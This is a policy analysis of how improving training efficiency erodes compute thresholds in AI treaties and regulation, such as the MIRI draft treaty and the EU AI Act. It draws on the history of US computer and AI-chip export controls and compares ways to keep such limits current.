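Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as the MIRI draft does, and training becomes three times as efficient each year. After two years, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the treaty began. To keep the most capable legal model from improving, governments would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original level, or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

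In general, for a yearly gain of g:

limit needed after t years = original limit ÷ g^t

| Yearly gain | Earlier run that a legal run matches after two years | Limit needed after two years | Time until the limit needed is 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 5.0 years |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |
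| 10-fold | 10^26 | 10^22 | 2.0 years |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 years |

The last column matters because the MIRI draft requires no approval or monitoring below 10^22 FLOP. Once the compute needed to match the best model allowed on the treaty's first day falls to that level, a developer can train an equally capable model without telling anyone. Even at the slowest rate in Tadepalli's range, about 1.5-fold a year, this takes only 11 years, and the MIRI team expects its treaty might have to last for decades.

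The rate determines how soon developers could legally train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which the MIRI draft would have banned. Scher predicted that a year later an equally capable model would take around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, well within the limit. Scher's 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10^24, which would still be illegal, to 1.9 × 10^22, barely above the level where monitoring starts. The critic who considered Scher's method unreliable made a similar prediction, 3 × 10^23.

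The limit may start with a safety margin, because the MIRI team set it cautiously. If the danger began at 10^25 FLOP with the methods of the first year, the margin would be tenfold. Training efficiency that improved threefold each year would use up that margin in 2.1 years, and a sixtyfold yearly improvement would do so in less than seven months.

Small groups of chips also become more useful over time, so lowering the limit on training is not enough. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft exempts from monitoring, needs two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, then after two years the same cluster could reach the same capability in about 81 days. It would need about a week if efficiency improved tenfold a year, and about five hours if it improved sixtyfold.

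With a threefold gain each year, governments would have to cut the exempt cluster from 16 chips to five after one year and to one after two years to preserve the original two-year delay. Inspectors already have trouble finding a cluster of 100 chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Barnett also expects that controlling AI through compute will become infeasible if progress continues, for example once a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

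These calculations assume a steady rate, but progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the average rate. Governments would see steady gains weakening the limit and have time to respond, but a jump of that size could make an adequate limit about seven times too high within a month.

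### A reporting line that catches more models

A fixed threshold can also become too low for its purpose. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU AI Act's threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, while the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would by then be a hundredth of it, and would cover many developers far behind the leaders.

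OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released with open weights in August 2025, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A successor trained with twice as much compute would reach the European threshold of 10^25. In mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP. As a rough projection, if ordinary training runs grew as fast as the largest ones, a similar number would be above 10^25 by early 2027.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the rule is for. Models trained with just over 10^25 FLOP become more capable each year as methods improve. Lawmakers worried about a fixed danger, such as help with biological weapons, therefore have good reason to cover more models as more of them become able to provide that help. But the Act's standard is the level of the most advanced models, and a model trained with a hundredth of the leader's compute will often fall short of it. Its developer then has to rebut the presumption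 or accept duties meant for frontier companies.

Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. At the recent pace of growth, that would restore the original distance from the largest runs for about 20 months. It would also exempt some capable models. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained on just under 10^26 FLOP after 20 months would match one that would have taken about 6 × 10^26 at the start, some 60 times the original threshold. A regulator has to keep raising the threshold to follow the leading developers, or keep lowering it to hold capability constant.

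Going out of date is less of a problem for a threshold that sets a ban, since nobody may legally train above it. But the ban comes under more pressure each year, as more companies can afford a run that the treaty forbids.

### Do the largest runs still produce the best models?

Post-training, distillation and longer computation before each answer can all improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training compute count. One of Scher's comparisons shows the effect of longer answers. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed a Qwen model from seven and a half months earlier with about a tenth of the training compute, but it was more expensive to run because it wrote much longer answers.

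Someone who favors compute thresholds could answer that the largest training runs still produce the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that more compute in the first stage of training continues to improve models, and that companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data center investment. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year. Better methods would have added about 0.3 points a year at a fixed amount of compute, so nearly half of the improvement came from larger runs. Large developers can also use the better methods, so efficiency gains need not change who is ahead.

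This is a good argument for using compute to find the leading developers, though there are exceptions. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A threshold between their compute levels would have covered Grok 4 but missed GPT-5.

The argument gives less support to a permanent ban, because a much smaller training run will later be able to match today's frontier models. But it does suggest that compute limits can give governments time. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a training run of 10^27 FLOP. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, it would take more than six years before a run of 10^24 FLOP could reproduce it. At tenfold, it would take three years, and at sixtyfold about 20 months. Until then, governments could concentrate on the few organizations able to train at a larger scale.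 If progress is fast, Ho writes, novices could have enough compute to train such models themselves soon after the best models can help them develop biological weapons.

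## What happened to earlier export limits on computer performance?

A compute threshold in an AI treaty could go out of date, as earlier limits on computing did. From the early 1990s, the United States required a license to export computers above a certain speed, because fast computers help with designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. Officials raised that limit almost a thousandfold in ten years, then switched to a new measure of performance and kept raising the limit.

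### Limits that followed the market

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, added their own agreement in 1984. The controls were fairly simple at first because the world had only a few supercomputers, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). CoCom ended in 1994, and in 1996 governments replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser group whose members agree on a common list of sensitive goods but decide for themselves which exports to license.

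American rules measured a computer's "composite theoretical performance" in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. This estimate of raw speed depended heavily on the processor's clock rate. From 1996 the United States also sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan were in the first tier and needed no licenses. The third tier included Russia, China, India and Israel. Countries in the fourth, such as Iran and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

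| Year | License needed above | Buyers affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | All |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Most |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Third tier, civilian |
| 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Third tier, civilian |
| 2000 (February) | 20,000 MTOPS | Third tier, civilian |
| 2000 (August) | 28,000 MTOPS | Third tier |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Third tier |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Third tier |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Third tier |
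| 2011 | 1.5 weighted teraflops | Third tier |
| 2012 | 3.0 weighted teraflops | Third tier |
| 2014 | 8.0 weighted teraflops | Third tier |

By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed that defined a high-performance computer in 1992. If the 1996 limit had still applied, companies would have needed a license to sell many ordinary desktops to a Russian office.

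Officials based the limits mainly on what manufacturers were about to sell. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), they chose 28,000 MTOPS because it was slightly above the 26,000 MTOPS speed of the eight-processor computers they expected to be widely available by early 2001. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched the speed of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

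Sandia National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, suggested letting the limit rise automatically with sales of new chips. A government official told GAO that this was flawed because the limit would not be based on national security interests. The limits that officials were setting themselves were largely not based on those interests either.

Slower computers still had military value. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, with a 958 MTOPS supercomputer. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments listed 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. When President Clinton justified a 28,000 MTOPS export limit to Congress in August 2000, his report covered only 22 of these applications and did not assess how they would affect American security if other countries had them.

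The 1996 increase had a similar weakness. The government relied on a Stanford University study that concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already available worldwide and impossible to control. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticizes the study for giving no empirical evidence for these claims. GAO found that third-tier countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The Energy Department did not finish its own study of how such computers could help the Chinese, Indian and Pakistani nuclear programs until two and a half years after the limit was raised.

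The case for raising the limit was stronger by 2000 because buyers could link many small computers into a cluster instead of buying one fast machine. Clusters made from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, and a research center in India had built its own cluster. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said that clusters were harder to run than to build, but requiring a license for each large machine could no longer keep this much computing power from a determined government.

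Congress tightened the rules once in this period. After the 1996 increase, exporters sent computers to China and Russia without licenses, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A law of November 1997 required companies to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and gave officials ten days to object. By August 1999 the government had approved 4,092 such exports, and GAO reports that only 141 of the computers had needed a license. The notification level then rose too, reaching 28,000 MTOPS in February 2001.

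### A new measure after eleven years

Officials changed the performance limit much faster than they changed MTOPS, the measure used to set it. The Stanford study concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was becoming a poor basis for export controls. MTOPS did not account for how fast a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. At a meeting in 1997, government and industry experts found that computers' real performance differed from their MTOPS ratings by up to a factor of two. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1997 law required him to keep them.

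The replacement came in 2006 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that regulates exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind that scientific simulations need:

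adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

The limit was set in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second multiplied by a weight for the type of processor. The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for others. A vector machine therefore reached the limit of 0.75 at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion. The bureau chose 0.3 to reflect roughly how much less useful work ordinary machines did on a range of programs.

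The old formula had also counted operations on shorter numbers. Makers of cheap processors had added these for sound and video, and the bureau thought they overstated a chip's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. The new formula let officials keep controls on specialized supercomputers while freeing mass-market ones. In choosing 0.75, officials also considered clusters that China had already built from commercial parts.

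American officials proposed the new limit to the Wassenaar members in April 2005. The members agreed in December, and the United States applied it in April 2006. Later increases took longer, partly because the President had to report to Congress at least 60 days before each one. In December 2009 the members agreed to double the limit, but the American rule, *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011), took effect in June 2011. In December 2011 the members agreed to raise it again, and the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) put that increase into force about seven months later.

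The usual reason given for raising the limits was progress in ordinary hardware. The bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) attributes the increase from 3.0 to 8.0 weighted teraflops to rapid advances in multicore processors, which most fast computers used by then. The United States raised the limit again in 2016.

Some limits went unrevised for years. While changing the formula in 2006, the bureau came across a limit of 500 MTOPS in another part of its regulations. It dated from the mid-1990s, and officials had overlooked it each time they raised the main limit.

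### AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China. The new rule covered individual chips, using a measure now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, which is above the limit of 4,800. Because AI training depends on operations on short numbers, TPP counts them again, after the bureau had excluded them in 2006. An A100 performs about 16 times as many 16-bit operations per second as 64-bit ones, so the 2006 formula would have badly underrated it for training AI.

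The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the A100's processing speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies could buy it without an American license, though it performed somewhat worse than the A100 in large groups of chips.

The bureau took a year to respond. Its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, dropped the connection test, so the A800 needed a license. It also introduced a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without this limit, a company could have sold small chips that were each under the TPP limit, and buyers could have combined them, much as they had built clusters in the 1990s. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, just below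 another of the new rule's limits, 2,400. In April 2025 the government started requiring a license for the H20, and three months later it said it would grant licenses.

Other changes have both tightened and loosened the controls. In January 2025 the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. By May 2025 a new administration had announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China. Officials now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed.

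A TPP of 21,000 is more than four times the 2022 limit, but a chip below it can still need a license. Exporters also have to meet conditions, including a quota described in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The combined TPP of the exported chips may not exceed half the combined TPP of those shipped to American customers. Unlike a limit on each chip, the quota limits the total computing power exported.

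The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses remote access to chips, since a Chinese company could rent time on restricted chips in a third country and train a model there. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license for advanced chips if a data center will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass the chips on, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

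This brings the controls closer to a definition by purpose. An H200 has the same TPP whoever rents it, so inspectors applying the new rule have to find out who the customers are and how much computing they use.

### Raising a limit and lowering one

Officials raised the old export limits because fast computers had become ordinary goods, whereas the parties to an AI treaty would have to lower its training limit as algorithms improve. When officials were slow to raise an export limit, companies had the nuisance of applying for licenses to sell harmless desktops. If the parties to an AI treaty are slow to lower its limit, developers can legally train models that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

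Whether a limit is raised or lowered also affects who objects. After the 1996 increase, the number of computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and few exporters would have complained. But if a treaty lowered its limit from 10^24 FLOP to 10^23, a company that had spent a year preparing a legal run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would have to cancel it, and would probably lobby its government to delay the change.

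American presidents raised the limit for third-tier countries fastest between July 1999 and January 2002, from 12,300 to 190,000 MTOPS, or about threefold a year. That pace would be just fast enough for an AI treaty if training efficiency triples each year, and far too slow if it grows tenfold. Between 2006 and 2014, when changing the limit required agreement among the Wassenaar members, it rose by only about a third each year. Officials in both periods were following the market and had little reason to move faster than it did, so neither rate is the fastest possible.

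The 2023 tightening is a closer precedent for lowering a limit. It shows that a government can make a legal product subject to licensing within about a year when it acts alone and mostly against foreign buyers. But a company needed only a month to announce a product that avoided the original rule.

Negotiating among rivals would be harder, and this history contains no real example of it. Wassenaar decides by consensus, but the bureau describes its members as "like-minded". Russia was a member even while the United States kept it in the third tier, and a higher limit gave Russian buyers access to faster machines. Close allies sometimes disagreed too. In 1993 the United States wanted to raise the limit in its agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS, but the Japanese government protested and agreed to only 1,500.

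China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and had no say in the limits on what it could buy. The governments that set those limits restricted sales to other countries, and none had to stop its own companies from building or using faster computers at home.

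## How could an AI treaty keep its definition current?

Governments that ban AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute have to keep lowering that limit as training methods improve, or choose a definition that needs fewer updates. The table applies the five tests of a definition to the main proposals.

| Proposal | Tracks the harm? | Measurable? | Applies before the harm? | Hard to dodge? | Stays valid? |
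|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technical body changes the compute limit | Crudely | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Only if the body acts in time |
| Restrict research into efficiency | Indirectly | Hardly | Yes | Not for small teams | Slows the decline |
| Filter by compute, then test capability | Better than compute alone | Testers may disagree | Only the filter does | Small models may escape | The test outlasts the filter |
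| Limit relative to the largest training runs | No, it tracks rank | If developers disclose their compute | Yes | Fairly | Updates itself |
| Efficiency-adjusted compute | Better than raw compute | No agreed method | Yes | Depends on the index | In principle |
| Rules for large developers | Poorly | Yes, from accounts | Yes | Small or secret projects escape | Weakens as costs fall |
| Control of chips | Crudely | Yes, once inspectors find them | Yes | Smugglers can hide them | Chip ratings do, safe amounts don't |

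None passes every test. The MIRI draft treaty combines three of them: a technical body, research restrictions and control of chips.

### A technical body that changes the number

The most obvious remedy is to let officials revise the limit without renegotiating the treaty. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body proposes changes to the thresholds. The body can test models trained within the limits, so it would learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. If waiting would create a security risk, its head can change a training limit immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it. The Council's first members are the United States and China, and each has a veto.

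The 30-day emergency power matters little when progress is steady, since even a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency adds only about 21% in that time. It matters more after a sudden jump in efficiency, but on day 31 either government can restore the old limit by withholding approval. Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as a safeguard against pressure to relax the limits. It also makes a limit that has become too lax harder to tighten, and as efficiency improves, a fixed limit becomes laxer every month without a vote.

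The draft's review conferences, held every three years, are too infrequent to make up for this. In three years, efficiency would grow 27-fold if it tripled each year, and a thousandfold if it grew tenfold each year.

The European Commission can already revise a compute threshold without reopening the law that set it. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires it to amend the 10^25 figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithms improve, though the European Parliament and the Council of member states can object. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to a change.

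Revising a definition late now has consequences, because the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover since August 2, 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A fixed timetable might help prevent late revisions. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, cites a survey in which American agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for reviews.

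The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a stronger procedure. Under Article 2(9), the parties can adjust the timetable for cutting a chemical that the treaty already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, even those that voted against it, without ratification by any parliament, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

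The parties used this power quickly. In 1987 they had agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs from mid-1998. An adjustment in 1990 turned this into a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries.

A treaty with a similar rule could lower its training limit even if one government objected. The United States and China would be hard to persuade to accept that for a technology their armed forces may come to depend on. Adding a new chemical to the Protocol, however, requires an amendment that governments must ratify. By the same logic, members of an AI treaty could vote to lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, but they would have to ratify an amendment to start counting the computation that models use after training.

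### Restricting the research that lowers the compute needed

Governments would have to revise the limit less often if training methods improved more slowly. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that significantly increases the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduces the compute it needs. The draft also covers methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and the design of better AI chips. The technical body would sort this research into work that governments monitor and work that they ban.

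Their main reason is that capability comes from both compute and methods, so better methods could still raise capability under a limit on compute alone. People learn from far less data than current models do, which Scher and colleagues take as a sign that much more efficient methods exist. Barnett, also at MIRI, thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

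The draft's list of approved techniques works in a similar way for monitored training runs. If F(C, t) is the least compute that reaches capability C with all the methods known at time t, the list replaces "all known methods" with a fixed set, L:

F(C, L) = the minimum of K(m, C) over all methods m in L

F(C, L) stays the same as long as L does, whatever researchers discover elsewhere. An unfamiliar method in the training code would also be evidence that somebody had done restricted research. But the list would have to cover how training data is selected as well as the code, because much of the past gain came from better data. The list also applies only to runs above 10^22 FLOP that developers declare.

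#### Scientific freedom

The draft would bar people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They point to the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. Courts have not settled whether the constitutional protection of speech allows this. A 1979 case might have settled it, but the government dropped its attempt to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

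Nuclear weapons research was easier to keep secret because governments ran the laboratories from the start. Private companies and universities developed modern AI, and many of its methods are in textbooks. Scher and colleagues also mention the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous genetic experiments. The agreement shows that scientists can accept limits, although the biologists gave up only particular experiments and kept improving their field.

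#### Scope

The wording of the restriction has already changed once. *Article VIII* of the earlier version, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts any improvement to frontier methods that raises the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". Read literally, that would include finding a way to run a chatbot on less electricity. The article also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

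The 2025 paper added the words "significantly" and "dramatically" and expressly permits work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and climate models. This is much easier to defend, but it does not cover small improvements that add up to a large one. Ten improvements of 20% each multiply to a gain of about sixfold. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes produced most of the gain they measured, so a rule that stopped only the biggest discoveries might still slow progress considerably. Officials would have to recognize those discoveries early, which is difficult if the benefits appear only in large training runs.

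#### Verification

A research ban gives inspectors very little to measure. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in some organizations. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international center did for Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994.

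Keeping track of a few thousand people seems possible, but the main AI conferences attract about 70,000, and millions more have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed. Barnett adds that a government may refuse to open its classified programs to inspectors even if it has nothing to hide, and its rivals would then have no way to be sure that it doesn't.

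Research restrictions also assume that people do the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of contributing much to superintelligence, and their draft lets people keep using them. A year later, Barnett wrote that companies were racing to automate AI research. If the companies succeed, interviewing human researchers will reveal much less, and inspectors will have to monitor what finished models do.

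### Compute first, capability tests second

Heim and Koessler favor a two-stage scheme that uses compute to filter models and then tests the capabilities of those that remain. The scheme could also require precautions at the first stage, as long as developers may drop any that turn out to be unnecessary. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats compute as a filter, partly because capability tests cost more and are not standardized.

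This arrangement stays current longer than a compute limit alone. The second stage tests for the danger itself, so it remains relevant when training methods improve. The filter still goes out of date, but governments can set it low because a harmless model that crosses it only has to be tested. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP to train with today's methods and the filter is at 10^22. If efficiency tripled each year, it would take more than six years before a dangerous model could be trained with too little compute to reach the filter. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, it would take three.

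Some models would need a lower compute threshold than others. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Officials may struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, according to the Institute for Law and AI's article.

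A low filter also requires a lot of testing. The same article counts more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP. The European Union's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit of that size might manage quick tests on 200 models, but it would not manage careful trials like the one that occupied a team of four for more than a year.

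A ban has a more basic problem with the second stage, because a model that fails the test already exists and its developer may not be able to prove that it has been deleted. Barnett describes verifying a model's deletion as an unsolved problem. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that needed 10,000 or more chips to train may run on a few. Two-stage rules therefore suit laws about release or safety precautions better than a treaty that forbids anyone to have the model.

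### Limits that adjust themselves

A rule could avoid repeated negotiations by tying its threshold to something that changes with the technology. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. They want to use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that regulators have a manageable number to examine. They recommend against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because that gets harder as algorithms improve.

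Like the EU's standard for high-impact capabilities, this threshold would rise as the most advanced models improve, so the rule could stop covering a model that is still just as dangerous.

In a ban, the same formula would keep lowering the limit. If the largest run of the past year used 10^26 FLOP, the limit for the coming year would be 10^25. Nobody could then legally exceed 10^25, so the next limit would be 10^24, and the one after that 10^23. This tenfold yearly fall matches Epoch AI's guess for the growth in efficiency only by coincidence, since reviewing the limit every six months would make it fall a hundredfold a year. If the formula used the largest run in history instead, the limit would never move.

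#### Adjusting compute for efficiency

Economists adjust prices for inflation so that they can compare sums of money from different years. Some researchers have proposed treating compute the same way, with thresholds in units such as "FLOP at 2023 efficiency". A simple version would be:

effective compute = actual FLOP × g^t

Here g is the yearly gain in efficiency and t is the years since the reference date. With a threefold gain, a run of 10^23 FLOP two years after the reference date counts as 9 × 10^23 and stays below a limit of 10^24. With a sixtyfold gain, the same run counts as 3.6 × 10^26, far above the limit. Published estimates of g cover that whole range, so the parties would argue about the index instead of the limit.

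An average index also treats all developers alike, although some are many times more efficient than others. Measuring each one's efficiency would be more accurate, but inspectors would need to know the developers' methods and agree on a benchmark for comparing their efficiency. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

#### Covering developers instead of models

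Lawmakers can also place duties on companies above a certain size, as the FRONTIER Act does with its revenue and spending tests. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took a similar approach. It would have covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. As chips got cheaper, the cost test would have kept the law from reaching smaller and smaller companies.

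A rule for large developers, defined by revenue or spending, can cover their research and unreleased models. But money is a poor measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that costs $100 million today will cost about $11 million in two years, even if chips don't get any cheaper. The rule would then miss many of the organizations able to produce that capability. It would also be hard to use in a treaty, since a secret government laboratory has no revenue and does not publish its spending.

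### Chips as the controlled item

Chips are the part of AI most like nuclear material, because inspectors can count them, read their serial numbers and put seals on the racks. Under the MIRI draft, governments would register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and update the register at least every 90 days. They would normally give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction.

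AI chip production is currently easy to monitor because few companies are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. The draft would also let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year.

An H100's rated speed will be the same in ten years, much as a uranium sample keeps its enrichment. But the same chip can train a new model, answer questions with an old one or forecast the weather, so inspectors also have to know what it is being used for. In a review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, Ansari reports that software has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested such software against a developer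 trying to disguise the work.

A meter inside the chip would be more direct. H100s already have counters that record FLOP, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could probably interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough. That is at least five and a half years in total. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 420 in that time. Ansari argues that the meters can be breakable as long as inspectors can detect tampering. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

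Until such meters exist, inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables would hinder training but still allow finished models to run. Barnett warns that researchers keep publishing better ways to train over slow connections, so a rule about cables could also go out of date.

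### The lowest limit that inspectors could enforce

Lowering a training limit achieves little once people can break it on hardware that nobody monitors. The most that such hardware can do is:

computation out of inspectors' sight = unmonitored computing speed × time

The table shows how much training groups of H100s working together could do in a year at half their top 8-bit speed. The last two columns give the time until governments would have to lower an original limit of 10^24 FLOP to that amount.

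| Unmonitored H100s | FLOP in one year | If efficiency triples each year | If efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 16 | 5 × 10^23 | 7–8 months | 3–4 months |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^24 | Already above the limit | Already above the limit |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | Already above the limit | Already above the limit |

Within eight months, the limit would have to be so low that the largest cluster the MIRI draft exempts from monitoring could exceed it by running for a year. Governments could then exempt only smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues mention eight chips as a possible cutoff. After about three years at the slower rate, governments would have to monitor even single H100s.

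The lower rows concern clusters that are illegal but hard to find, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could locate even 1,000 chips. A government that hid 100 chips could do three times the banned amount of training in a year. Detecting a project that small would depend on intelligence agencies, sales records and whistleblowers. Cutting the limit from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would make more training illegal without making it easier to detect.

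People could also link several small clusters, though the draft's memory limit is meant to make this harder. Barnett also suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between sites, but warns that skilled adversaries might disguise it.

How long a compute ban can last depends on how much training compute a dangerous model needs and how much people can use undetected. Restricting research slows the fall in the compute needed, and tracking chips limits the compute that people can use undetected. If a dangerous model comes to need less compute than people can hide, changing the treaty's compute limit will not restore the ban.

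### Who would agree to a number that changes?

Governments that sign a treaty with a revisable limit promise to obey a number that somebody else may choose later. The EU's member states have accepted this from the Commission, but they share a parliament and a court. Under the MIRI draft, a country outside the Executive Council could recommend amendments but would be bound by whatever the Council agreed. To leave, it would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. These conditions would discourage countries from leaving, and probably some from joining.

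The Council's members would have reasons to distort the evidence. A country whose companies find a better training method gets a stronger model from every legal run, so it benefits from keeping the method secret and the limit unchanged. Declaring the method would also be risky, because the technical body shares information about declared runs with both the United States and China. A ban on publishing new methods would make evidence even scarcer. Today's estimates of efficiency come largely from models that companies have released and described, so the technical body would have little beyond the declared runs.

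A treaty could avoid some of these arguments by making cuts the default. It might cut the limit by a factor of 1.7 every six months, about threefold a year, unless the Executive Council agreed unanimously to hold it. A veto would then keep the cut in place, and every government would know the scheduled limits before it signed. The original Montreal Protocol similarly listed dated cuts in CFCs, which later meetings made stricter.

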